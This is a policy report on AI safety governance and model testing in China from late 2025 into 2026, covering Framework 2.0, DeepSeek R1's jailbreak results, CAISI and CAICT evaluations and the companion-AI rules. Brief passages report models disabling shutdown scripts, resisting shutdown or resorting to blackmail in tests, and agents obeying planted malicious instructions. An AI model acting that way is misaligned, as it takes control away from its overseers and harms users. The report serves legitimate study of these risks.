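# AI safety in China, October to December 2025

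## Who sets AI safety policy in China, and what was in place by October 2025

In October 2025, China had no general law on artificial intelligence. It relied on a few binding regulations for particular kinds of AI service, a growing number of technical standards, and a broad non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version (Framework 2.0) was published on 15 September. The regulations deal mainly with what AI services show to the public. Framework 2.0 covers a much wider set of risks, including job losses, the spread of weapons knowledge and loss of human control over AI systems. Outside observers disagree about how seriously China takes AI safety, partly because they start from different documents.

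The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator of AI, the internet and data. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and drafts most Chinese AI safety standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. Its blue book on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), is a practice guide for companies.

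Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, is an important English-language source on all three. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and a yearly report, and runs its own risk monitoring of AI models. It is also an interested party. Its founder, Brian Tse, has advised leading AI companies and think tanks, according to the Bush China Foundation's profile, *Brian Tse*. In his Time op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, he attacked the idea that Chinese indifference to safety gives the United States a reason to race ahead. Concordia does report findings that count against that message. *AI Safety in China #23*, for instance, points out that new official guidelines on AI emergencies barely address frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models through misuse or loss of control.

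### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It covers a model that helps someone build a bomb, a server with a security vulnerability, and a chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer about Taiwan. English translations vary. TC260's own English title for its framework uses "Safety", while the lawyer Liza Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, used "Security" for the first version of the same document. Concordia's translators sometimes use both words. *AI Safety in China #20* translates an official slogan as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

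Critics see the last of these as the central issue. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, argued this in 2025 based on a national standard for the safety of generative AI services. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and guard against 31 listed risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A set of sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville's group also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and praised government policy. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also gave the official line.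 One question to three models is very limited evidence, but the text of the standard supports the argument without it.

Colville was responding to people who think Chinese and Western views of AI risk are converging, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Singer had pointed to a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, to test their models for safety. Colville replied that ten of the 17 also contributed to the standard with the socialist values at the top.

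Other evidence also points to growing concern about frontier risk, some of it from close to the leadership. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI cited a Communist Party plenum of July 2024 that called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The official study materials, which Xi Jinping co-edited, treat AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside biosecurity and natural disasters. A year after the plenum, Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned of losing control over AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Not everyone in official circles sees the risk as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that loss of control is a real risk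 but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term.

The two camps agree on more than their exchange suggests. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) agree that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. They argue that other concerns have joined it. So far, those concerns appear mostly in documents that developers don't have to follow.

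### What binds a developer

Chinese AI policy forms a ladder, with harder instruments at the top and softer ones below.

| Rung | In place by October 2025 | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | General statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law; no AI law | Yes, but with few duties specific to AI |
| Regulation | CAC-led rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services | Yes, if the developer provides such a service |
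| National standard | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services, issued in April 2025 and in force from 1 November | Voluntary in form, hard to avoid in practice |
| Framework | Framework 2.0 | No |

Little had changed in national law. The government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, and two groups of scholars wrote drafts. Ng reported in 2024 that a senior official of the National People's Congress, the legislature, had since signalled a preference for using existing rules flexibly and running local trials. The revision of the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 added an article on AI but no new duties for developers.

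The regulations require a company to register with the CAC and assess the safety of its own product before offering a generative AI service. Ng observed that if regulators came to worry about biological weapons, they could add that subject to the self-assessment, so a tool built for content control could be used against frontier risk without a new law. However, the rules target service providers and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to an article in the journal *Science* by leading Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, which Concordia AI summarised. A laboratory that publishes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) but provides no service with it therefore falls largely outside the rules. The article recommends "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because misuse of open ones could cause extreme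 harm.

A company that ignores TC260's voluntary standards risks failing the CAC's filing process, which a model must pass before it can launch legally. The CAC's self-assessment has largely followed a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 and then began turning into the national standard that Colville criticised. The February document included a passage on the long-term risks of deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, but it set no concrete tests for them. Ng found that the first draft of the national standard, three months later, omitted this passage, which was the part most relevant to frontier risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the final text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), questioned whether the stricter measures can be enforced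 in an industry with such fierce competition and rapid releases.

Even the lowest-ranking documents have some influence. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a standard to measure companies against. The interview, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), was about the framework's third version, but the second had the same legal status.

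### Framework 2.0

The CAC guided the work on Framework 2.0, and the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT), also under the CAC, organised the drafting, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is a TC260 technical document. Sheehan and Singer found that its acknowledgements cover much of the Chinese AI policy world: government-adjacent technical bodies, universities, research laboratories, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

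The text covers nearly thirty risks of three kinds. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms or poor data. Application risks arise in use. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment, from job losses to energy demand. The core of the document pairs these risks with technical countermeasures. Broader policy measures follow, including a call for an AI safety assessment system, along with more than thirty guidelines arranged by stage of a product's life. Under these guidelines, for example, a developer should be able to roll back to an earlier version during research, and an operator should keep logs.

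The first version of the framework did not grade risks by severity. The law firm DLA Piper, in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), contrasted its simple classification of risks with the European Union's AI Act, which has four risk levels and separate duties for each. Framework 2.0 has five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note by European standards experts in China.

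As a hypothetical example, not one from TC260, suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about parking and opening hours. Its risk is low because it does little more than look things up, a mistake would only cause a wasted trip, and a few hundred people use it each day. If the hospital then lets the same chatbot decide which emergency patients see a doctor first, its intelligence and scale stay the same, but a mistake can now kill someone, so the grade might rise to "considerable". If a more capable system that orders tests and changes prescriptions on its own takes over this work in every hospital in a province, all three factors are high, and a grader could defend "major" or worse.

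The boundaries between grades are a matter of judgement. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and the drafters ask the regulators of each sector to adapt it. TC260 began recruiting participants for a formal grading standard ten days after the release. The method also suits open-weight models poorly, because two of its three factors describe how people use a system, and a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot know who will use it, for what, or how widely.

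### What the second version added, and where it is thin

The clearest addition in Framework 2.0 is its discussion of open-weight models. Chinese companies had released many of them during the year, with government support, and Sheehan and Singer regard the framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks. The two risks the drafters name are that a defect in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious models of their own. Their response is little more than a sentence saying that developers should strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. Assessment alone doesn't fix a flaw, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Chinese researchers were already working on more direct remedies. A team at South China University of Technology, whose paper Concordia AI described, trained a model to meet dangerous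 requests with harmless but irrelevant answers, so that an attacker who retrains it for harm damages its general ability to follow instructions.

The 2024 text's only mention of employment was a vague remark about changing attitudes to work. The new text predicts "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor." It also includes concerns that students could stop thinking for themselves and that users could become emotionally dependent on AI.

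The 2024 version of the framework already covered misuse of dual-use technologies and AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", according to DLA Piper's table of its risks, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited it with a substantial treatment of frontier risks. Framework 2.0 goes into more detail. It warns that terrorists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model as it answers. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. This limits what the model learns in training, but it doesn't stop the system from retrieving such material when it answers.

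On loss of control, a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI begins by calling for humans to keep the final decision, and the drafters propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch works only if an operator runs the system and the system does not interfere. By September 2026, TC260 had reason to doubt the second condition. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cited industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task. It also acknowledged that others can strip the safeguards from an open model and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

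Geopolitechs likens the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The comparison is fair for logging and version control, but the second version's instructions on the most serious risks are still very short.

### Who the framework is for

If Framework 2.0 is mainly diplomacy, it is weak evidence of what Chinese regulators will do. It shows signs of being written for a foreign audience. TC260 published an official English translation, as it had in 2024, and presented the first version as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Framework 2.0 calls for countries to share information about AI threats and for work on global rules through the United Nations and other forums. An expert interviewed by China Daily described it as a further alignment with international norms.

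Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. Their best evidence is what happened after version 1.0. Within four months TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to put it into practice, and by the autumn of 2025 some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Standards that companies must follow are stronger evidence of the intended audience than a translation, which takes little effort to produce. The timing of Framework 2.0 also suggests a domestic audience. The CAC released it during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different and vaguer proposal on international cooperation in applying AI. Sheehan and Singer think the framework has a secondary use abroad, as an example of a Chinese approach for other governments to study, but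 they find no groundwork in it for any specific international agreement.

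## What DeepSeek's Nature paper and other tests showed about Chinese models

Two days after TC260 released Framework 2.0, which warned about open-weight models, *Nature* published a paper on R1, the best known of these models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For the paper's safety report, DeepSeek tested R1 against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time.

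In response to peer reviewers, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and gave more detail on its training data and safety. The latest version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also contains the safety report. DeepSeek concedes in its ethics statement that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It adds that further training could undo a public model's protections.

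### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek compared R1 with four rival models and with V3, its own non-reasoning model built on the same base. It used six public benchmarks on subjects such as scams, self-harm, social bias, hate speech and copyright. On one of them, XSTest, models also lose points for refusing harmless questions.

For an internal test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The jailbreak test combined these questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks. DeepSeek reported its own models' results with and without the filter it runs on its official service.

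| System | Average on six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6% | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.6% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92.2% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 95.3% | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 91.5% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.3% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
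| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 85.9% | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 95.0% | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The benchmark average hides R1's worst result. DeepSeek gives R1 a single score on five of the six benchmarks, each above 94%. On HarmBench it gives two scores, 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes the 35.0% to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, but gives no breakdown to verify this. When the test left out R1's visible reasoning, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0%, so some of the unsafe material appeared only in the reasoning.

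DeepSeek concludes that R1's inherent safety is "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison is fair for plain questions. It also holds across 50 languages, where R1 without the filter scored 74.2% on a combined safety measure and GPT-4o scored 75.2%. But when jailbroken, R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o.

Part of that gap may arise because the rivals' results include any external filters their makers use. DeepSeek blames the lack of such a filter for the weakness of open models in general. But V3 without a filter gave unsafe answers to only 36% of the jailbreak prompts, so something about R1 itself must matter too. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, a March 2025 paper by outside researchers, also found DeepSeek's models robust against direct harmful requests but vulnerable to jailbreaks, with R1, which displays its reasoning,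 riskier than V3.

The paper largely omits the most severe risks. Some of the internal questions concern terrorism and cybercrime, but they test whether R1 answers improperly, not how much its answer would help someone commit the crime. DeepSeek reports no test of whether R1 could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, or could carry out a cyberattack on its own. It also reports no test of whether R1 deceives its operators, replicates itself or resists shutdown.

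### Why the filter doesn't protect a downloaded model

The filter is separate software that runs alongside R1 on DeepSeek's servers. It checks each user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with eleven safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the system withdraws the answer. The standards cover both senses of *anquan*. They forbid help with weapons and hacking, and they require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations".

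The filter raised R1's refusal rate on plain questions from 6% to 27%, and under jailbreaks the combined system refused 87% of requests. The low rate of unsafe answers in the table therefore comes mostly from blocked conversations, and much less from R1 giving safe and useful replies.

Someone who downloads R1 gets the model's parameters but not the filter in DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar filter and publishes the instructions it gives to V3, which they can adapt. A conscientious company may well do so, but a person who wants harmful answers has no reason to, and can switch off any filter on a machine they control. CAICT's blue book of January 2026 similarly said that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models, because the harm arises somewhere along a complicated chain of developers and users.

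### Praise for the peer review, and an American evaluation

Most of the early reaction was not about safety. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, in *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM* (2025), celebrated the peer review and DeepSeek's statement that it had not relied on competitors' outputs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* led with the same statement and the low cost of training. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and one of the paper's reviewers, did connect it to safety, calling it "a very welcome precedent" and saying that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks.

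Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that industry experts hoped other Chinese companies would become more open about safety. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered a July 2026 safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, did not answer either.

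The safety report seems to have received little public discussion between October and December 2025. A more critical review appeared later in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. Its author, an AI governance researcher, explained it in the blog post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The researcher objects to the limited safety evaluation and possible contamination of the training data, questions the peer review, and calls for standard documentation of training data and independent audits. The objection to the safety evaluation is sound because DeepSeek chose the internal questions, the judging method and the comparison models.

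On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1 and its May update, R1-0528. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, yet it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Some of these agents sent phishing emails or passed on login details.

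CAISI was not a neutral examiner. Its instructions came from President Trump's AI Action Plan, and in the announcement the commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, a political measure opposite in kind to those in Chinese tests. Still, its main security finding, that jailbreaks defeat the model most of the time, matches DeepSeek's own, though the two tested different versions with different questions.

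One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. NIST's summary doesn't include a separate jailbreak score for it, but if it was part of the 8% group, an open-weight model can have stronger safeguards than R1.

CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than DeepSeek's best. Weak safeguards matter less in a less capable model, so they matter more as Chinese models improve. NIST later found that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but it scored 32% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

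### Concordia's risk monitor

In November 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to try to measure models' capabilities and safeguards together. The platform follows models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia summarised its first report in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* and described the platform as China's first to focus on catastrophic risks.

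Each model gets a capability score, from tests of potentially dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score, from tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests. The platform combines the two into a risk index, which is high when a model is capable and poorly protected. For example, a hypothetical model A might score 80 for capability and 50 for safety. Model B, with the same safety score but 60 for capability, would be less risky than A because it can do less. Model C, with the same capability score as A but 90 for safety, would also be less risky than A because it refuses more harmful requests.

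Over the year to the first report, the highest index recorded for any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. Trends differed among models from the same country. Among American families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low in all four areas, but xAI's Grok accounted for the sharp rise in loss of control. Among Chinese families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risks.

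Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe, which raised their risk. Open-weight and proprietary models were broadly similar in capability and safety, though the most capable models were mostly proprietary. This complicates DeepSeek's view that open models have a special problem with jailbreaks. On a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in every jailbreak test, so many proprietary models evidently did worse.

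Concordia scores capability and safeguards separately, and its biology results show most clearly why. Four models did better than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Yet on one of two tests using harmful biological questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

The index has no natural unit, so a 50% rise does not mean a catastrophe has become 50% more likely. The headline figures track the highest risk score so far, which can never fall, so they leave out the later improvement at DeepSeek and Qwen. Loss of control is the hardest of the four risks to measure. Concordia relies partly on an honesty test, reasoning that a dishonest model might misstate its abilities or intentions. Dishonesty is a plausible warning sign, but a model can lie in a test without being able to escape human control.

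The first edition of 2026, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to Concordia AI. An August update, after a second version of the platform launched, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT works more closely with the state and with the companies it tests. On 24 November 2025 it published a long report on AI safety, with full results for 15 open-source coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, dates the tests to July.

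CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The worst results came when testers asked in ordinary language for harmful code. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time against more advanced prompt attacks. They resisted in 53.7% of cases when testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

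Ding points out that most of the results do not name the model. A company choosing a coding model therefore cannot tell which to avoid. The report does name R1 in one case. A joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. This result fits DeepSeek's own finding that R1's visible reasoning can be less safe than its answers, although "sensitive" in a Chinese content test may mean something quite different from "dangerous".

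The same report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT set priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Loss of control rated very high on severity but low on likelihood and maturity. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots ranked higher, as a medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is already in use, even though each leak does less damage.

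This is a reasonable way to allocate this year's inspections. It works less well for a danger that takes years to prepare for, because safeguards started once the technology is mature may come too late. CAICT partly allowed for this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The omission of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is harder to explain, because CAICT's own president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of that risk.

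CAICT paid more attention to loss of control over the following months. The January blue book cited foreign experiments in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of a test scenario. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, adding categories for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its 2025 results had covered only coding models and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, as AI Safety in China noted, and it was unclear when the rest would follow.

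### How far the results can be compared

The percentages from these tests cannot be ranked together. R1's 86% under DeepSeek's jailbreaks and R1-0528's 94% under CAISI's come from different questions and attacks, so they do not show that the May update made the model worse. CAICT's blue book describes this as an industry-wide problem, because results from different institutions are hard to compare without agreed methods and data.

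Only DeepSeek could switch its own filter on and off and measure the difference. It also had an incentive to present R1 well, which makes the 86% more believable than a flattering figure would be. Concordia's repeated tests of many developers are better for following trends and comparing named companies, but a refusal score doesn't measure how much damage an answer would do when a model fails to refuse.

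CAICT came closer to answering that question by checking whether the attack code worked, though working code does not guarantee a successful attack. In a study summarised by Concordia AI, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions tested seven leading models in more realistic conditions in 2025. The models managed some simple tasks with a single vulnerability, did much worse on networks of several machines, and never got past real defences such as firewalls. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion may not hold for later models, since Concordia's indices had risen by August 2026.

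The main results from DeepSeek, Concordia and CAICT also leave out models retrained to remove their safeguards. For an open-weight model, such retraining may matter more than any jailbreak, since anyone who succeeds once can share the retrained model.

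## How the safety framework, the Cybersecurity Law and the five-year plan dealt with AI

A bad result in these tests carries no legal penalty by itself. Official rules determine whether a developer has to act on one, and Chinese authorities were working on three sets of them in the autumn of 2025. TC260 and the CAC began turning Framework 2.0 into standards and regulations. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the Communist Party's Central Committee published its priorities for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The only new legal duties for AI companies concern chatbots that form emotional bonds with their users, a risk listed in Framework 2.0. By the summer of 2026, none of this work had produced a duty aimed specifically at frontier risk.

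### From risk grades to working procedures

TC260 sought participants for the risk-grading standard soon after releasing Framework 2.0. It released a draft for public comment almost ten months later, on 15 July 2026, according to the business information site China Briefing. The site gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027, but the year may be a misprint, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release.

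TC260 applied the framework in a draft practice guide, issued in January 2026 for organisations in any industry that use AI. An organisation planning an AI system first identifies its risks using Framework 2.0 and grades the system on the five levels. It then rates the safety capability of everyone who will build or run the system, and no rating may be lower than the system's grade. If a hospital chatbot that decides which emergency patients see a doctor first were graded three ("considerable") and the software company behind it were rated two, the hospital would have to help the company improve or find another supplier. The hospital would also have to plan for human takeover and emergency shutdown, and name one person with primary responsibility for safety.

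Staff from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and two large state banks helped write the guide, so it had support from companies that would use it. But practice guides are voluntary, and this one relied on national standards for grading and capability ratings that TC260 had not finished.

### An emergency guide without loss of control

On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0, TC260 released a practice guide on responding to security incidents in generative AI services. TC260 had opened a consultation on the draft in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. Concordia AI connects the guide with Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for emergency management of AI, but the draft predates both that call and Framework 2.0.

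The guide covers three types of incident. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, data incidents include leaks and the poisoning of training data, and cyberattacks include tampering with a model. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories, probably because it divides incidents more finely. Companies grade incidents on four levels, based on the importance of the service and data, the business loss and the harm to society. Concordia AI gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second highest.

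Providers should set up response teams, hold drills, and monitor their models' inputs and outputs. When something goes wrong, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and they should report significant incidents to regulators. Afterwards they audit what happened and update their plans.

The guide omits the most severe risks in Framework 2.0. It has no loss-of-control scenario and, apart from brief references to cyberattacks, does not cover dangerous misuse. The guide classifies a chatbot sharing hacking techniques as a content incident. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reflects this emphasis on content in its title, though the guide also covers attacks on AI services.

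Concordia AI expects the procedures to build capacity that could later be used to handle frontier risks. That is plausible for the response teams and reporting lines. It is less clear for the monitoring, which looks for bad output and outside interference, because a model that deceives its operators may show signs of neither.

### Binding rules on human-like AI

The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and "engage in emotional interaction with humans" (as translated in Singer and Sheehan, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, 2026). Framework 2.0 had listed addiction to such products as a risk three months earlier, and Singer and Sheehan see the draft as a response to that concern.

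The CAC and four other government departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) covers them article by article. Readers can compare it with Singer and Sheehan's account of the draft to see what changed.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
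|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction of any kind, possibly including most chatbots | Ongoing emotional interaction only; customer service, question answering, and work and study tools fall outside |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent from each user | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| A user at risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and promptly contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
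| Minors | A guardian must permit companionship services | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; a guardian must permit other human-like services for children under 14 |
| Elderly users | An emergency contact at registration; no imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance on healthy use and prominent risk warnings |

The CAC dropped or narrowed the provisions that would have burdened companies most, and became stricter about children. Singer and Sheehan had predicted the change to the rules on training data, because almost all the companies train their models on users' conversations. They had also doubted that the CAC would impose such heavy duties on every chatbot, because doing so would damage China's competitiveness.

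The remaining rules still bar providers from designing a service to replace real social contact or induce addiction. Providers must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, with a further reminder after every two hours of continuous use. A provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial branch of the CAC before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done this. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation endangers life and has harmful consequences, so the regulators' power to order a service to stop is a greater threat to a large company.

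The duties deal with emotional harm, privacy and prohibited content. The draft's Chinese text, which accompanied the CAC's notice, includes the phrase "prevent abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控). The phrase describes the aim of supervising these services and has little to do with people losing the ability to stop a model.

So a risk on Framework 2.0's non-binding list became subject to binding rules within seven months. The framework may not have been the main cause. China had long restricted minors' gaming time, and its 2023 rules on generative AI already included a vague call to combat addiction. Chinese policy experts were also discussing the American company Character.AI, which a Florida mother sued after her teenage son's suicide. The CAC therefore had a familiar problem, a foreign scandal and ready remedies. It has none of these for loss of control, so the speed of the companion rules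 is a poor guide to how soon that risk might be regulated.

As with earlier AI rules, the CAC left technical details to a standard, and TC260 called for proposals while the regulation was still a draft. One difficulty was defining an emotional interaction. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, suggested that the rules should cover a conversation that shows any two of three signs: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, changes its answers based on the results, and replies in a structured, empathetic style.

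### What TC260 did next

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, a subject previously covered by a group that also dealt with topics such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the new group, and its vice-chairs include officials from CNCERT and CAICT. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to AI Safety in China.

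The priorities TC260 published on 4 April were closer to everyday products: risk grading, capability ratings, human-like services, AI agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could help against frontier risk, but the list does not include weapons or loss of control. Agents had become urgent because OpenClaw, an AI agent, was spreading quickly in China. Soon after other agencies warned of security flaws, TC260 drafted a guide to installing and using OpenClaw safely.

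By April 2026, more than six months after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 had not updated its plan for the standards that would implement it. The plan for the first framework had followed within four months, and Sheehan and Singer cited this as evidence that the framework was meant for a domestic audience. The delay weakens their argument a little, though the grading standard and the companion rules show that work continued without a new plan.

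### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

The AI clause was a late addition to the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC had proposed amending the law in 2022, mainly to keep it consistent with newer laws on data and privacy. The draft that legislators first considered in September 2025 did not mention AI, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). Some members of the legislature's Standing Committee, local authorities and members of the public then asked for a response to AI's rapid growth. A legislative committee proposed a clause on 24 October, and the Standing Committee passed the amendment four days later. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

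Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* includes an English text of Article 20, under which the state is to support research on AI and algorithms, promote training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision". The state is also to use AI to improve cybersecurity. The committee's version ended with the healthy development of AI, to which the adopted version adds its "application".

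Article 20 is in the chapter on support and promotion, which sets out what the government does for cybersecurity. Companies' duties are in other parts of the law, and the penalty clauses refer to them by article number. No penalty clause in the amending decision cites Article 20, so the article contains nothing for a developer to violate.

Other parts of the amendment matter more to an AI company that runs online services, because they apply to network operators in general. The maximum fine for an ordinary operator that failed in its security duties was previously 100,000 yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). After a large-scale data leak, the fine can now reach 2 million yuan.

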